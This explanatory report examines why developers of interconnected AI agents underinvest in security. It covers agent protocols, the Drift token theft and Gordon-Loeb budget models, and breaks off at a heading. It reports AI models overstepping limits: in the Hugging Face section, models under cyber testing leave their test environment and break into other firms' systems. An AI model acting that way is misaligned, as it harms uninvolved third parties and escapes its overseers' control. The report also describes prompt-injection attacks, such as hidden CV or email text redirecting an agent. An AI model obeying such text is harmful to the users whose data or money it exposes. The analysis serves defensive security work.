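# Underinvestment in security when AI agents from many developers interconnect

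## What it means for connected AI agents to be under-secured

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes actions for someone, such as reading their email, searching websites, changing records in a company's database or paying a bill. Agents from different firms now hand work to one another, along with instructions, personal data and permission to enter other systems. A weakness in one firm's agent can therefore cause losses for a second firm, or for customers who never dealt with the first. If each firm counts only its own losses when it sets its security budget, the group may end up with less protection than would be worth paying for, which economists call underinvestment.

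In this report, the *developer* is the firm that builds or runs an agent and decides what to spend on its security. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, splits this role among the makers of the underlying model, the firms that offer the agent to users and the suppliers of its tools, but one word is usually enough for questions about spending. *Agent* always means the software here. Economists use the word for anyone who makes decisions, and *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) points out that in law an agent is someone with authority to act for another and bind them.

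### How agents from different firms connect

A language model without tools can only suggest steps, so the user has to open the calendar, find the document and send the email. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes this as the user becoming the model's hands. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to remove that work. The protocol is a common format for connecting AI systems to outside software. A company that wants agents to use its service runs an MCP server, a program that lists the available actions, such as looking up an order, and carries them out on request. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the protocol's software kits had passed 400 million downloads a month and Claude's directory listed more than 950 servers.

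When the software at the other end is itself an agent, the two can communicate through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025. *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), a post from the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both protocols, explains how this works. An agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and delegates a task, with no person arranging the handover. The two then exchange text, files, web addresses or structured data until the agent doing the task returns the finished product. More than 150 organisations back the protocol. Huawei uses it between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps, and Google Cloud and PayPal are extending it to shopping, with a further protocol to authorise the payments.

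A2A assumes that the partner agent is opaque. The delegating side sees an agent card, a task number and the task's stages. It cannot see the partner's tools, memory, model or internal plan, according to an explainer from the Agentic AI Foundation. This lets competitors work together without opening up their systems, but it also prevents each developer from inspecting how well the other secures its agent. Since March 2026, an agent card can carry a cryptographic signature, which proves who published the card but does not show how careful the publisher is.

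Agents also connect less visibly, through stored access tokens. An access token is a string of characters that a service accepts in place of a password. A customer approves the connection once, and the developer keeps the token so that its agent can return without asking again. Anyone who steals the token can often do whatever the agent could do until the token expires or someone cancels it. In 2025, attackers stole tokens from Drift, a sales chat agent, and used them against hundreds of companies. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) adds that most deployments reuse the credentials of a person or an existing service. The receiving system then cannot distinguish the agent from its user, and after several agents have delegated work in turn, it may be impossible to establish which of them acted.

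All of these are *links*, meaning channels through which one developer's agent can pass data, instructions or access rights to another's system. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues judge that security was a secondary aim for the designers of both protocols. The MCP specification has required a recognised standard for issuing tokens since June 2025, though developers apply it unevenly. A revision in July 2026 tightened the rules. When announcing that revision, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported that implementers spend most of their integration time on authorisation, the process of deciding who may do what.

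### How an attacker can plant instructions

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any document it has fetched as a single run of text. An attacker can exploit this by writing something the model will later read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter whose system uses a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. Security specialists call this attack indirect prompt injection.

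Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database executed them. Programmers eventually found a way of submitting queries that keeps a visitor's input from ever running as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that language models will be fixed as completely, because a model only predicts what text comes next and has no internal boundary between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to favour trusted instructions, and they can label outside content and screen it for suspicious passages. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed but don't rule them out, so David C puts more weight on fixed limits on what the agent can do. If an agent reads email from strangers, it should not have powers that its owner would refuse to give them.

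Such limits make agents less useful. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, an email from an unknown sender contains hidden text that directs an email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. The attack works only if the agent can read strangers' mail, search the inbox and send messages out. Removing any of these abilities blocks the attack, but also removes part of the reason for having an email agent. Investment in security therefore has to include lost convenience and lost sales as well as salaries and software.

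Connecting agents spreads this problem, because the model also reads replies from partner agents. If an attacker controls a partner, or a tool the partner uses, those replies can contain planted instructions too. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent's tools can give it weaknesses that its own developer knows nothing about.

### The booking network

In a hypothetical example, three agents from three developers together book and pay for travel. *Assistant* works for the traveller and can access their calendar, email and personal details. When the traveller asks for a hotel near a conference, Assistant delegates the search to *Booker*, which reads listings on many hotel and airline sites and chooses among them. *Payer* holds the traveller's stored permission to charge a card, and pays when Booker sends it a payment request in the proper form.

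Booker reads by far the most text from strangers. Suppose a fraudulent hotel listing contains a planted instruction that makes Booker ask Payer to pay for a room that does not exist. The request is correctly formed and comes from a known partner, so Payer charges the card. The traveller loses the money unless Payer's developer or the bank refunds it. Booker's developer may lose a commission and some goodwill. The same listing might also lead Booker to ask Assistant for passport details that no hotel needs, and then pass them on.

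Booker's developer is best placed to prevent all this. It could check listings more strictly, restrict which hotels Booker may send money to, or have a person confirm unusual bookings. But it would bear the whole cost, including lost business from customers who leave for a faster rival, while much of the benefit would go to travellers and the other two developers.

### When a breach is evidence of underinvestment

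The *external loss* from a breach is the damage that falls on others and that the breached developer does not pay for. The traveller's stolen money is an external loss as long as Booker's developer does not repay it. If a contract or a court makes the developer repay it, the loss becomes the developer's own and enters its budget.

Security spending reduces expected loss, which is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability. The first measures usually reduce it a lot and later ones less. A developer's *private optimum* is the level of spending that minimises the sum of that spending and the developer's own expected loss. The economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the standard model for calculating it in 2002. The *social optimum* minimises spending plus expected loss for everyone affected, which in the booking network includes travellers, banks, honest hotels and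 all three developers. *Underinvestment* is the amount by which developers' actual spending falls short of the social optimum.

Developers' actual security spending may also differ from the private optimum. Booker's developer might spend too little even for its own interests, because it misjudges its risk or is short of cash. Better information could correct the misjudgement, but it would not prevent external losses, because a developer who knows that others will bear the damage still has no financial reason to prevent it.

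Some attacks succeed at either optimum. At the social optimum, the next precaution would cost more than the harm it would prevent, so developers rightly leave it out. With AI agents, the remaining risk is probably substantial, given that David C expects prompt injection to persist as a problem that firms have to manage. The only sure way to keep planted instructions out of Booker would be to stop it from reading hotel listings, which it needs to do its job.

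Evidence of underinvestment would be a precaution that the developer left out and that would have cost less than the expected losses it would have prevented, counting everyone's losses and using what the developer could have known at the time. A theft through Booker is therefore not enough to show underinvestment. A year without incidents is also weak evidence of adequate security, because careless firms are sometimes lucky.

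### Where the incentive argument comes from

The idea that insecurity has economic causes took shape around 2000. Its best-known early statement is *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, which begins with fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof fell on the customer, who found it almost impossible to meet, so banks there grew careless and waves of fraud followed. Anderson concluded that problems are likely wherever the party able to protect a system is not the party that suffers when protection fails.

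American banks spent less on security than the European banks but had less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. Anderson (2012) recalled in *Security Economics*, a later memoir, that this had puzzled him until the economist Hal Varian explained it in 2000 as moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. Bad incentives can thus lead firms to spend money badly, so an outsider who compares only the size of their security budgets may rank them in the wrong order.

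Another of Varian's examples is closer to connected agents. Attackers were taking over large numbers of home computers and using them to flood websites with traffic. Varian observed that a computer owner might happily pay $100 for software to protect the machine, but would hardly pay $1 to stop it from being used against Amazon or Microsoft. Varian proposed charging the cost of such attacks to the network operators from which the traffic came, since they could press their users to install protection. In the *Economics* chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, Anderson (2020) compares the situation to air pollution, because people who connect insecure machines do not bear the full consequences. Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, link the rise of research on security economics to systems that combine machines from owners with divergent interests, a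 description that fits Assistant, Booker and Payer.

Anderson also argued that insecure products win markets because a firm racing to establish a platform needs other companies to build on it, and strict security makes their work harder. Shipping early and fixing later is therefore a rational plan. The agent protocols loosely fit this explanation, since connection came first and stricter authorisation and signed cards came later. But that sequence is weak evidence of motive, because Google handed A2A to a neutral foundation within a few months and Anthropic did the same with MCP after about a year.

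Schroeder de Witt and colleagues set out a research agenda for a field they call multi-agent security. Much of it concerns AI agents that misbehave together, for instance by colluding in secret. Underinvestment is a narrower problem that can arise even among honest firms whose agents have no hidden aims. The agenda claims that security across the whole network resembles a public good. A developer who pays for monitoring or careful protocols bears the full cost, while most of the benefit goes to others, so standard economics predicts too little spending. This prediction comes from theory, not from measurements of developers' budgets. The agenda also claims that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system, so testing each one alone cannot settle whether the network is safe. This would hold even if every developer had a generous budget. Three well-funded developers could each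 harden their own agent and still leave the links between agents unguarded, because the shared identity registries and activity logs that would help are of little use until many firms adopt them.

Judging whether a network of connected agents is under-secured first requires knowing who can cause a loss, who bears it, and how much each developer would spend on security if it considered only its own interests. It then requires knowing how each developer's choice depends on the others', whether the network is only as safe as its least careful member, and where attackers are likely to aim. The answers determine which remedies are worth trying, such as liability, minimum standards, refusal to connect and insurance.

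## Finding out who can cause a loss and who pays for it

To judge whether a group of connected agents is under-secured, an assessor first lists each agent's links to other firms' systems, along with the data that someone misusing each link could read and the actions they could take. The assessor then identifies the firms that could prevent a breach and the people and firms that would lose money from one. The external loss is whatever other parties lose that the breached developer does not repay.

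Making the list is difficult. The software firm Salesloft got its own list wrong during an emergency in August 2025.

### The Drift token theft

Salesloft owns Drift, the sales chat agent. Drift held access tokens for its customers' business records, which many customers keep in databases run by Salesforce.

Before the theft, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, from March to June 2025 and spent those months exploring Salesloft's and Drift's systems, according to an investigation summarised by The Record, a security news site. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 August until at least 18 August, the intruder used Drift's tokens to copy large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce databases, including user details and support cases. The intruder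 then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services.

CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* cites a Google analyst who said that one token stolen from Salesloft had given access to the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. By September, The Hacker News (2025) counted only 22 companies that had confirmed they were. The count of 22 probably understates the thefts, since a company can stay silent. The figure of 700 is a better guide to the scale of the clean-up, because an organisation had to investigate before it could know that it had lost nothing.

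Drift's customers did most of the clean-up. Larsen and colleagues advised them to review every service they had connected to Drift, replace the credentials, search their own records for exposed secrets and check their logs for misuse. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* adds that most of the affected companies examined the data that might have leaked and, where they found their own customers' secrets in support tickets, warned those customers. Salesloft also had costs, since it brought in Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, and Drift disappeared from Salesforce's app marketplace. Nobody has published a total for either side, so the ratio of Salesloft's loss to everyone else's is unknown.

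Salesloft was in the best position to prevent the theft, since it held the tokens and the intruder had been in its systems for months. Its customers could also have limited the theft by giving Drift narrower access or keeping passwords out of support tickets. These facts don't yet prove that anyone underinvested in security. When Salesloft published its findings, it was still unclear how the intruder had entered the GitHub account. Without knowing that, nobody can say which precaution was missing or what it would have cost.

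Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce on 20 August, which stopped the theft there. At first, Salesloft said customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. Google then cancelled those tokens, switched off its connection to Drift and told Drift's customers to treat every token stored there as compromised. A company that used Drift only with email had therefore believed for several days that it was safe.

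Support tickets are a less obvious gap in the list. A business that had never heard of Drift might have pasted a cloud password into a support request to a supplier that used Drift. The password would then have been stored in the supplier's Salesforce database, where anyone with Drift's token could read it. Mandiant had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials when CyberScoop asked in late August, but an attacker could have used such a password against the business, which had no contract with Salesloft and no means of checking its security.

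### How much access firms give to agents

The damage from a stolen token depends on what the token permits. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) distinguishes monitoring and threat detection, which make a breach less likely, from narrow permissions and separated data, which limit the damage once a breach has happened. A firm can spend heavily on monitoring and detection and still leave an agent able to do enormous harm.

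Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary. In addition, 79% reported that agents created access routes that were hard to monitor, and only 22% applied their access rules consistently. Choi does not give the survey's sample size or sponsor. The figures are self-reported, and "more than necessary" could mean one spare permission or full control of a database. The alliance's members include companies that sell security products, which have an interest in alarming results. The survey supports the view that excess access is common, but it does not measure how much extra loss that access causes.

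Choi also cites a 2025 IBM finding that 97% of organisations that had reported a security incident involving AI lacked proper AI access controls. This figure needs even more care, because without the matching figure for organisations that had no incident, we cannot tell whether the missing controls made any difference.

The inventory should record what each token allows rather than what the agent normally does with it. If a chat agent's token can export the whole database, the possible loss is the whole database, even if the agent has looked up only one customer at a time for years.

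### The Hugging Face intrusion

A complete inventory of links can still leave out a victim. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. During the testing, the models left their test environment and broke into other companies' systems. The main victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the intrusion to 9–13 July. Graber's *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (2026) counts about 1,200 coordinating agents, of which 684 attacked. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) later found that its models had also used four accounts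 on four other services during the incident.

Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July and reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and announced its involvement on 21 July, five days after the first disclosure (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). During those five days, Hugging Face knew it had suffered a loss but had nobody to ask for compensation. It might still have nobody to ask if OpenAI had never traced the activity.

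Hugging Face had to close the flaws the agents had used, rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, and its own teams worked around the clock. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens, which gave a very large number of people a small task. It has not put a dollar figure on any of this.

More is known about OpenAI's costs. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reports that the company used 3 million hours of AI chip time to investigate, which three infrastructure experts valued at between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI may have taken those chips from its research instead of paying for extra ones, but that would change the estimate little, because the lost research is also a cost.

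OpenAI also paused parts of its training for two weeks and adopted safeguards that add about 20% to the computing needed for some training, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Not all of this should be counted as damage from the intrusion. The safeguards are a security investment rather than a loss, and OpenAI told reporters that they were not a direct reaction to this incident. An unreleased model called Astra had separately reached the level of cyber risk at which the company had promised to pause.

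The harm to Hugging Face is a fairly clear external loss. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, write that the models "imposed a real cost on an uninvolved third party". Hugging Face had no part in the test and no say in how OpenAI ran it. Zick (2026), in *When AI Becomes The Hacker*, quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who called such a case "a classic externality", meaning a cost that one party's activity imposes on others. The loss is external to OpenAI even if Hugging Face, which had flaws of its own and fixed them afterwards, could also have prevented it. Those flaws do affect who should take the next precaution, which depends on who can do so most cheaply.

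The size of the external loss is much less certain. Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited, and OpenAI's known costs may well exceed Hugging Face's. If so, OpenAI had a strong reason of its own to prevent the incident, and its failure may have come more from misjudging the risk than from indifference to other people's losses.

OpenAI does describe a precaution it left out. It already monitored its models' written reasoning during many training runs, but not during these evaluations. It estimates that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The July version might have done worse, and extending it would have cost something. Still, this comes closer to evidence of underinvestment than anything known about Drift, because OpenAI was already using the tool elsewhere.

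It is not yet settled who will ultimately pay. *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, published by The Next Web, reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to commit $100 million of computing power to help the platform's community build cyber defences. OpenAI had not agreed by 27 July, and California has since sued the company over the incident (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). The $100 million is the amount Delangue requested, not a measure of the damage. If OpenAI agreed, it would give up the computing power and Hugging Face's community would gain it, so the payment would change who was worse off without adding $100 million to the harm from the intrusion.

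Hugging Face had not accepted tasks from OpenAI's agents or given them a token for the test, so no list of OpenAI's links for that test would have included it. The case shows that capable agents can harm firms they have no connection with, but it reveals little about how connected partners behave towards each other. Unlike a partner, Hugging Face could not inspect an agent card, agree on terms in advance or decline to connect. The Drift theft is the closer precedent for a network of agents that work together, although a careful inventory should also allow for unconnected parties.

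### The losses in the booking network

For the booking network of Assistant, Booker and Payer, an inventory of what an attacker could do through Booker might look like this:

| Link | Access it carries | Who could prevent misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel sites to Booker | Text that Booker's model reads | Booker's developer, by screening listings |
| Assistant to Booker | Travel dates, names and passport details | Booker's developer, or Assistant's, by withholding details that a hotel does not need |
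| Booker to Payer | Requests to charge a traveller's card | Booker's developer, or Payer's, by capping or checking payments |

Booker's developer appears in every row. The other two developers can each protect one link, but neither can keep an attacker out of Booker.

Now suppose that a breach at Booker leads to $4 million of fraudulent card charges before anyone notices. Payer's developer refunds $3 million of this and travellers never recover the rest. With the other costs, which are equally invented, the losses are as follows:

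| Who bears the loss | What it consists of | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Booker's developer | Investigation, repairs and rebooking travellers | $4m |
| Payer's developer | $3m in refunds and $1m to reissue card permissions | $4m |
| Customers | $1m in charges not refunded and $1m to replace cards and passports | $2m |
| **Everyone** | | **$10m** |

Booker's developer bears $4 million, and the external loss is $6 million. Assistant's developer loses nothing in this example, though in practice some travellers would probably blame it.

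The most common mistake in such a table is to count a transfer as a loss. A refund moves money from Payer's developer to a traveller. Recording the full $4 million of fraudulent charges under customers and the $3 million of refunds under Payer's developer would give a total of $13 million, because $3 million would be counted twice. Compensation is also a transfer. If a contract made Booker's developer repay the $4 million that Payer's developer lost, the loss to Booker's developer would rise to $8 million and the external loss would fall to $2 million, but the total would stay at $10 million. Such a payment can change how much Booker's developer is willing to spend on security, but not how much security is worth buying for the group as a whole.

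The stolen money is strictly a transfer too, since the thieves now have it, but the table counts it as lost because security spending is not meant to benefit thieves. If travellers leave Booker for an equally good rival, the rival gains the commissions that Booker's developer loses. The $4 million excludes these commissions because they cancel out in the total for society, though Booker's developer will rightly include them in its own budget.

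Missing an indirect link causes the opposite error and makes the total too low. Suppose Payer also sent each receipt, including a trip description written by Booker, to the expense agent of the traveller's employer. An attacker who controlled Booker could then plant instructions in a receipt and reach that agent, although Booker had no direct connection to any employer. If employers lost $2 million in this way, the external loss would be $8 million, and an inventory that covered only Booker's direct partners would miss a quarter of it.

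To find such routes, someone has to follow each piece of text and each token past the first recipient. Booker's developer can't do this alone, because it can't see inside Payer and may not know that the receipts go anywhere else. Payer's developer knows they do, but has no particular reason to ask who wrote the descriptions.

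## Working out what one developer would spend on its own

A breach at Booker would cost its developer $4 million and everyone else $6 million. How much the developer will spend to prevent one also depends on how much protection each dollar buys. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) combines the loss from a breach with the protection each dollar buys in a model that much later work on security budgets builds on.

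### The Gordon-Loeb model

The model describes a firm that protects one set of information, such as a customer list or a website, over a single period. Its vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security. In the original model, the potential loss, L, is the damage from a breach multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a plain-language guide to the model, includes the probability of an attack in v instead. There, v is the probability of a breach, L is the damage, and v × L is the expected loss before any new spending.

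The firm then spends an amount z, which lowers the chance of a breach from v to S(z, v). Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar lowers it further, but by less than the dollar before, and that no amount of money brings it to exactly zero. The firm chooses z to minimise its total expected cost:

S(z, v) × L + z

At the best level of spending, one more dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. This is the first-order condition, −S′(z, v) × L = 1, where S′ is the rate at which the chance of a breach changes with spending. Below that level, another dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss, so the firm should spend more. If the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss, the firm spends nothing.

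Gordon and Loeb also assume that the firm is risk-neutral, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $10 million like a certain loss of $100,000. They exclude catastrophic losses because few managers would be risk-neutral about a loss that could destroy the firm. The model takes v as given, although Booker's risk partly depends on what other developers do.

### Booker's budget

Suppose that Booker has a 25% chance of a breach each year, and that spending z reduces it to 0.25/(1 + z/$100,000). The first $100,000 halves the risk to 12.5%, the second brings it down to 8.3% and the third to 6.25%. With this curve, the first-order condition becomes:

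(1 + z/$100,000)² = 0.25 × L/$100,000

If the developer counts only its own $4 million, the right-hand side is 10. Its private optimum is therefore to spend about $216,000, which leaves a 7.9% chance of a breach.

Gordon and co-authors added external losses to the model in 2015. *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains that they replaced the firm's own loss with the total loss to the firm and everyone else. For Booker, L becomes $10 million and the right-hand side becomes 25, so the socially optimal spending is $400,000 and the remaining risk is 5%.

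| Yearly figures, rounded | Counting only its own $4m | Counting all $10m |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | $216,000 | $400,000 |
| Chance of a breach | 7.9% | 5% |
| Developer's expected loss | $316,000 | $200,000 |
| Everyone else's expected loss | $474,000 | $300,000 |
| **Total expected cost** | **$1,007,000** | **$900,000** |

Booker's developer underinvests by $184,000. Spending that extra money would reduce its own expected loss by only $116,000, so it would be $68,000 a year worse off. Everyone else would be $174,000 better off.

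The gap can be much worse for a developer with little at stake. On this curve, the first dollar is worth spending only if the developer's own expected loss exceeds $100,000. A developer that would lose less than $400,000 in a breach would therefore spend nothing, even if its customers and partners stood to lose millions.

### The 37% rule

Gordon and Loeb examined curves of the form v/(αz + 1)^β, which include Booker's, and curves of the form v^(αz + 1). The constants α and β describe how effective the spending is. For both families, the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

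The best amount to spend is easiest to derive for a curve on which each dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, S = v × e^(−kz). Let x be the expected loss that the first dollar prevents, which is k × v × L. The best amount, as a share of the expected loss, is then ln(x)/x. This share peaks at 1/e, when x is about 2.7. It is smaller at lower values of x because security prevents too little loss to justify spending much, and at higher values because the firm needs less of it.

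Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that the rule holds for any log-convex curve, meaning one on which each extra dollar removes the same or a smaller proportion of the remaining risk. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) credits Baryshnikov with an independent proof. Lelarge argues that this shape is natural when protections work independently, because each one multiplies the remaining risk by some fraction and a sensible firm buys the most cost-effective ones first.

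Other curves break the rule. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), Willemson considered threats that a firm can remove completely at a finite price, and found cases where the best level of spending is close to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition on the curve's smoothness raised the figure to close to 100%. In those cases the curve is almost a straight line, so if the first dollar is worth spending, nearly all the others are too. Some earlier counterexamples, though not all, had dropped the assumption of diminishing returns.

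Willemson's cases may matter for agents because a developer can sometimes remove an ability instead of making it safer. If Booker could request payments only to hotels it had used before, a fraudulent new listing could not get money that way. Booker would also lose bookings, possibly many.

Even where the rule holds, it gives only an upper limit on spending, and that limit depends on whose losses the firm counts. Booker's developer has an expected loss of $1 million before any spending, so the rule would cap its budget at $368,000. That cap would rule out the $400,000 that is best for everyone.

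### Hidden quality and the race to market

Besides the $4 million, Booker's developer would count any commissions it lost to a rival after a breach. If it expected to lose $2 million this way, it would treat a breach as costing it $6 million and would spend about $287,000, which would close more than a third of the gap.

That only works if customers know whom to blame. A traveller deals with Assistant, sees a charge from Payer and may never have heard of Booker. Before a breach, the traveller has even less to go on, because a carefully secured agent and a careless one produce the same hotel booking. A signed agent card doesn't help, since it only proves who published it. A developer that pays for better security therefore can't easily charge more for it, while a rival that doesn't pay for it can charge less. Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of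 used cars, in which buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay extra for a good one.

Competition on speed can lower the developer's security spending further, because testing delays a launch and extra confirmation steps make an agent slower to use. Suppose each dollar Booker's developer spends on security also costs it a dollar of profit, because some customers go to a faster rival. Each dollar of security then costs it two dollars, and its best budget falls from $216,000 to about $124,000, with an 11.2% chance of a breach. If the rival serves those customers equally well, its gain offsets the lost profit, and the social optimum remains $400,000. However, slower service makes travellers worse off, and an assessor should count that loss.

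### Choosing how much AI to deploy

Gordon and Loeb take what needs protecting as given, but in Choi's model the firm chooses both how widely to deploy AI, α, and how much to spend on protecting it, d. Wider deployment makes the firm more productive, with diminishing returns. It also increases the chance of a breach, α/(α + d), and the damage from one, λ × α × θ. Here θ is the AI's capability, and λ is the severity of a breach, which depends on how well the firm limits access and contains damage.

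Capability appears in the damage term because Choi's main assumption is that firms whose controls lag behind the technology give more capable AI broader access. Choi presents this as a condition that only some firms meet. A firm can break the link between capability and access by giving each system only the access it needs.

The firm's best protection budget is √(λθ) − 1 for each unit of AI it deploys, or nothing if λθ is 1 or less. If λ is above 1, better AI at first makes the firm deploy less, because the added security burden outweighs the added productivity. Once θ exceeds λ, further improvements make it deploy more. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. The result assumes the firm has no competitors. Choi adds that competition could push firms to adopt advanced systems even when those systems lower the firms' value, which would raise the total risk.

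Choi then supposes that outsiders lose e dollars for every dollar the firm loses. From society's point of view, λ becomes (1 + e)λ. The firm now deploys too much AI and protects each unit too little, but its total security budget may be too high.

Choi's illustration for financial services shows how this can happen. It sets θ at 2 and λ at 1.25, and assumes that outsiders lose as much as the firm does. On its own, the firm deploys 1.84 units of AI and spends 1.07 on protecting them. Under Choi's formulas, the social optimum is about 0.53 units with 0.65 spent on protection, which is less in total but more than twice as much per unit.

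The exact numbers mean little, because Choi scaled λ from IBM's estimates of breach costs in different industries and notes that no dataset records how access grows with capability. But the logic still applies to Booker, whose developer might do more good by having it read fewer sites or hold no passport details than by adding $184,000 of screening. Someone who looked only at the budget would miss that option, and might even mistake a cut in spending for carelessness.

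### Whether competition makes firms safer

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a market in which one company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safer, then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies add their own safety training and compete for customers. When the model misbehaves, for instance by giving bad legal advice about a cancellation, only the agency bears the loss, through a damaged reputation or a fine. This loss falls as safety spending rises, following a curve from the first Gordon-Loeb family.

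Each agency aims for a certain level of safety and pays for whatever the provider has not already supplied. If the provider supplies more, the agencies pay for less, but the combined level of safety never falls.

Competition can raise or lower investment in safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. With three or more agencies selling very similar services, they can even invest more than is best for customers and firms combined, by Tsoy's main measure of welfare. That measure leaves out the harm accidents do to customers, so the result doesn't show that society would get too much safety. Competition also reduces profits, and each additional competitor lowers the level of safety an agency aims for.

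The provider is more likely to underinvest. Its safety work benefits every agency, but it recovers only part of that benefit in fees. The agencies would sometimes gain as a group by paying it to do more, but they don't do so when each negotiates separately. Booker's developer and its rivals may well be in the same position with the company that makes their underlying model.

The encouraging result about competition applies less well here. Tsoy models everyday errors rather than attacks or catastrophes, and assumes that the firms are alike and that the model gives them only a modest cost advantage. Most importantly, Tsoy's agencies pay for their accidents. Competition gives Booker's developer a reason to avoid losses it bears itself, including lost customers if they can tell what went wrong, but no reason to avoid the $6 million that falls on others.

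### What an assessor can't yet estimate

All of these calculations depend on the breach function, the curve that relates spending to the chance of a breach. Booker's curve is invented, and nobody seems to have measured one for real AI agents. Even for ordinary software, Willemson saw no reason to assume that either of Gordon and Loeb's families of curves matched any real threat. One study of email viruses favoured the second family, but in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson called that evidence "rather remote", because the study had compared the second family only with the first.

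The choice of family matters most for systems that are very easy to attack. In the second family, halving a 99% chance of a breach costs about 69 times as much as halving a 50% chance, so a firm may rationally give up on its weakest systems. *Investing in Cybersecurity* gives a worked example in which a firm also spends less on the greater risk, but for a different reason. An imaginary appliance maker spends $4 million protecting a database with an expected loss of $20 million, but only $3 million protecting one with an expected loss of $80 million, because the guide assumes that the first few million dollars remove almost all of the larger risk.

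An outsider can't infer the curve from the developer's actual budget either. If halving Booker's risk took $400,000 instead of $100,000, the developer's private optimum would rise only from $216,000 to $232,000. The social optimum would rise to $600,000, so underinvestment would double to $368,000.

Agents make the curve harder to measure, since a developer that replaces its model every few months can learn only a limited amount from last year's breaches. Attackers also adapt. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models attackers who use AI to wear down a firm's defences. When attackers respond to the defences, each dollar of defence loses some of its effect, yet the firm's best level of spending rises. Without that response, the model reduces to Gordon and Loeb's. To account for timing, *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025)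 models attacks that come in bursts over time instead of using a single period.

An assessor who doesn't know the whole curve can still judge one precaution at a time. Suppose a check on new hotels would cost Booker's developer $50,000 a year. For everyone together, the check is worth having if it reduces the yearly chance of a breach by at least 0.5 percentage points, because 0.5% of $10 million is $50,000. The developer, counting only its own $4 million, would want a reduction of at least 1.25 points. If security testers estimate that the likely reduction is between those two figures, the developer would leave the check out even though everyone together would want it. The testers' estimate will be rough, but it is much easier to make than an estimate of the whole curve.

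## Working out how one developer's choice depends on the others'

The calculation of Booker's budget has so far assumed that the risk from its partners is fixed. But an attacker can reach Payer through Booker and Booker through Payer, so the value of protection to each developer depends on whether the other is protected. Economists call this interdependent security. Kunreuther and Heal's *Interdependent Security* (2002) introduced the standard model of it, with airlines as the main example.

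### The airline baggage game

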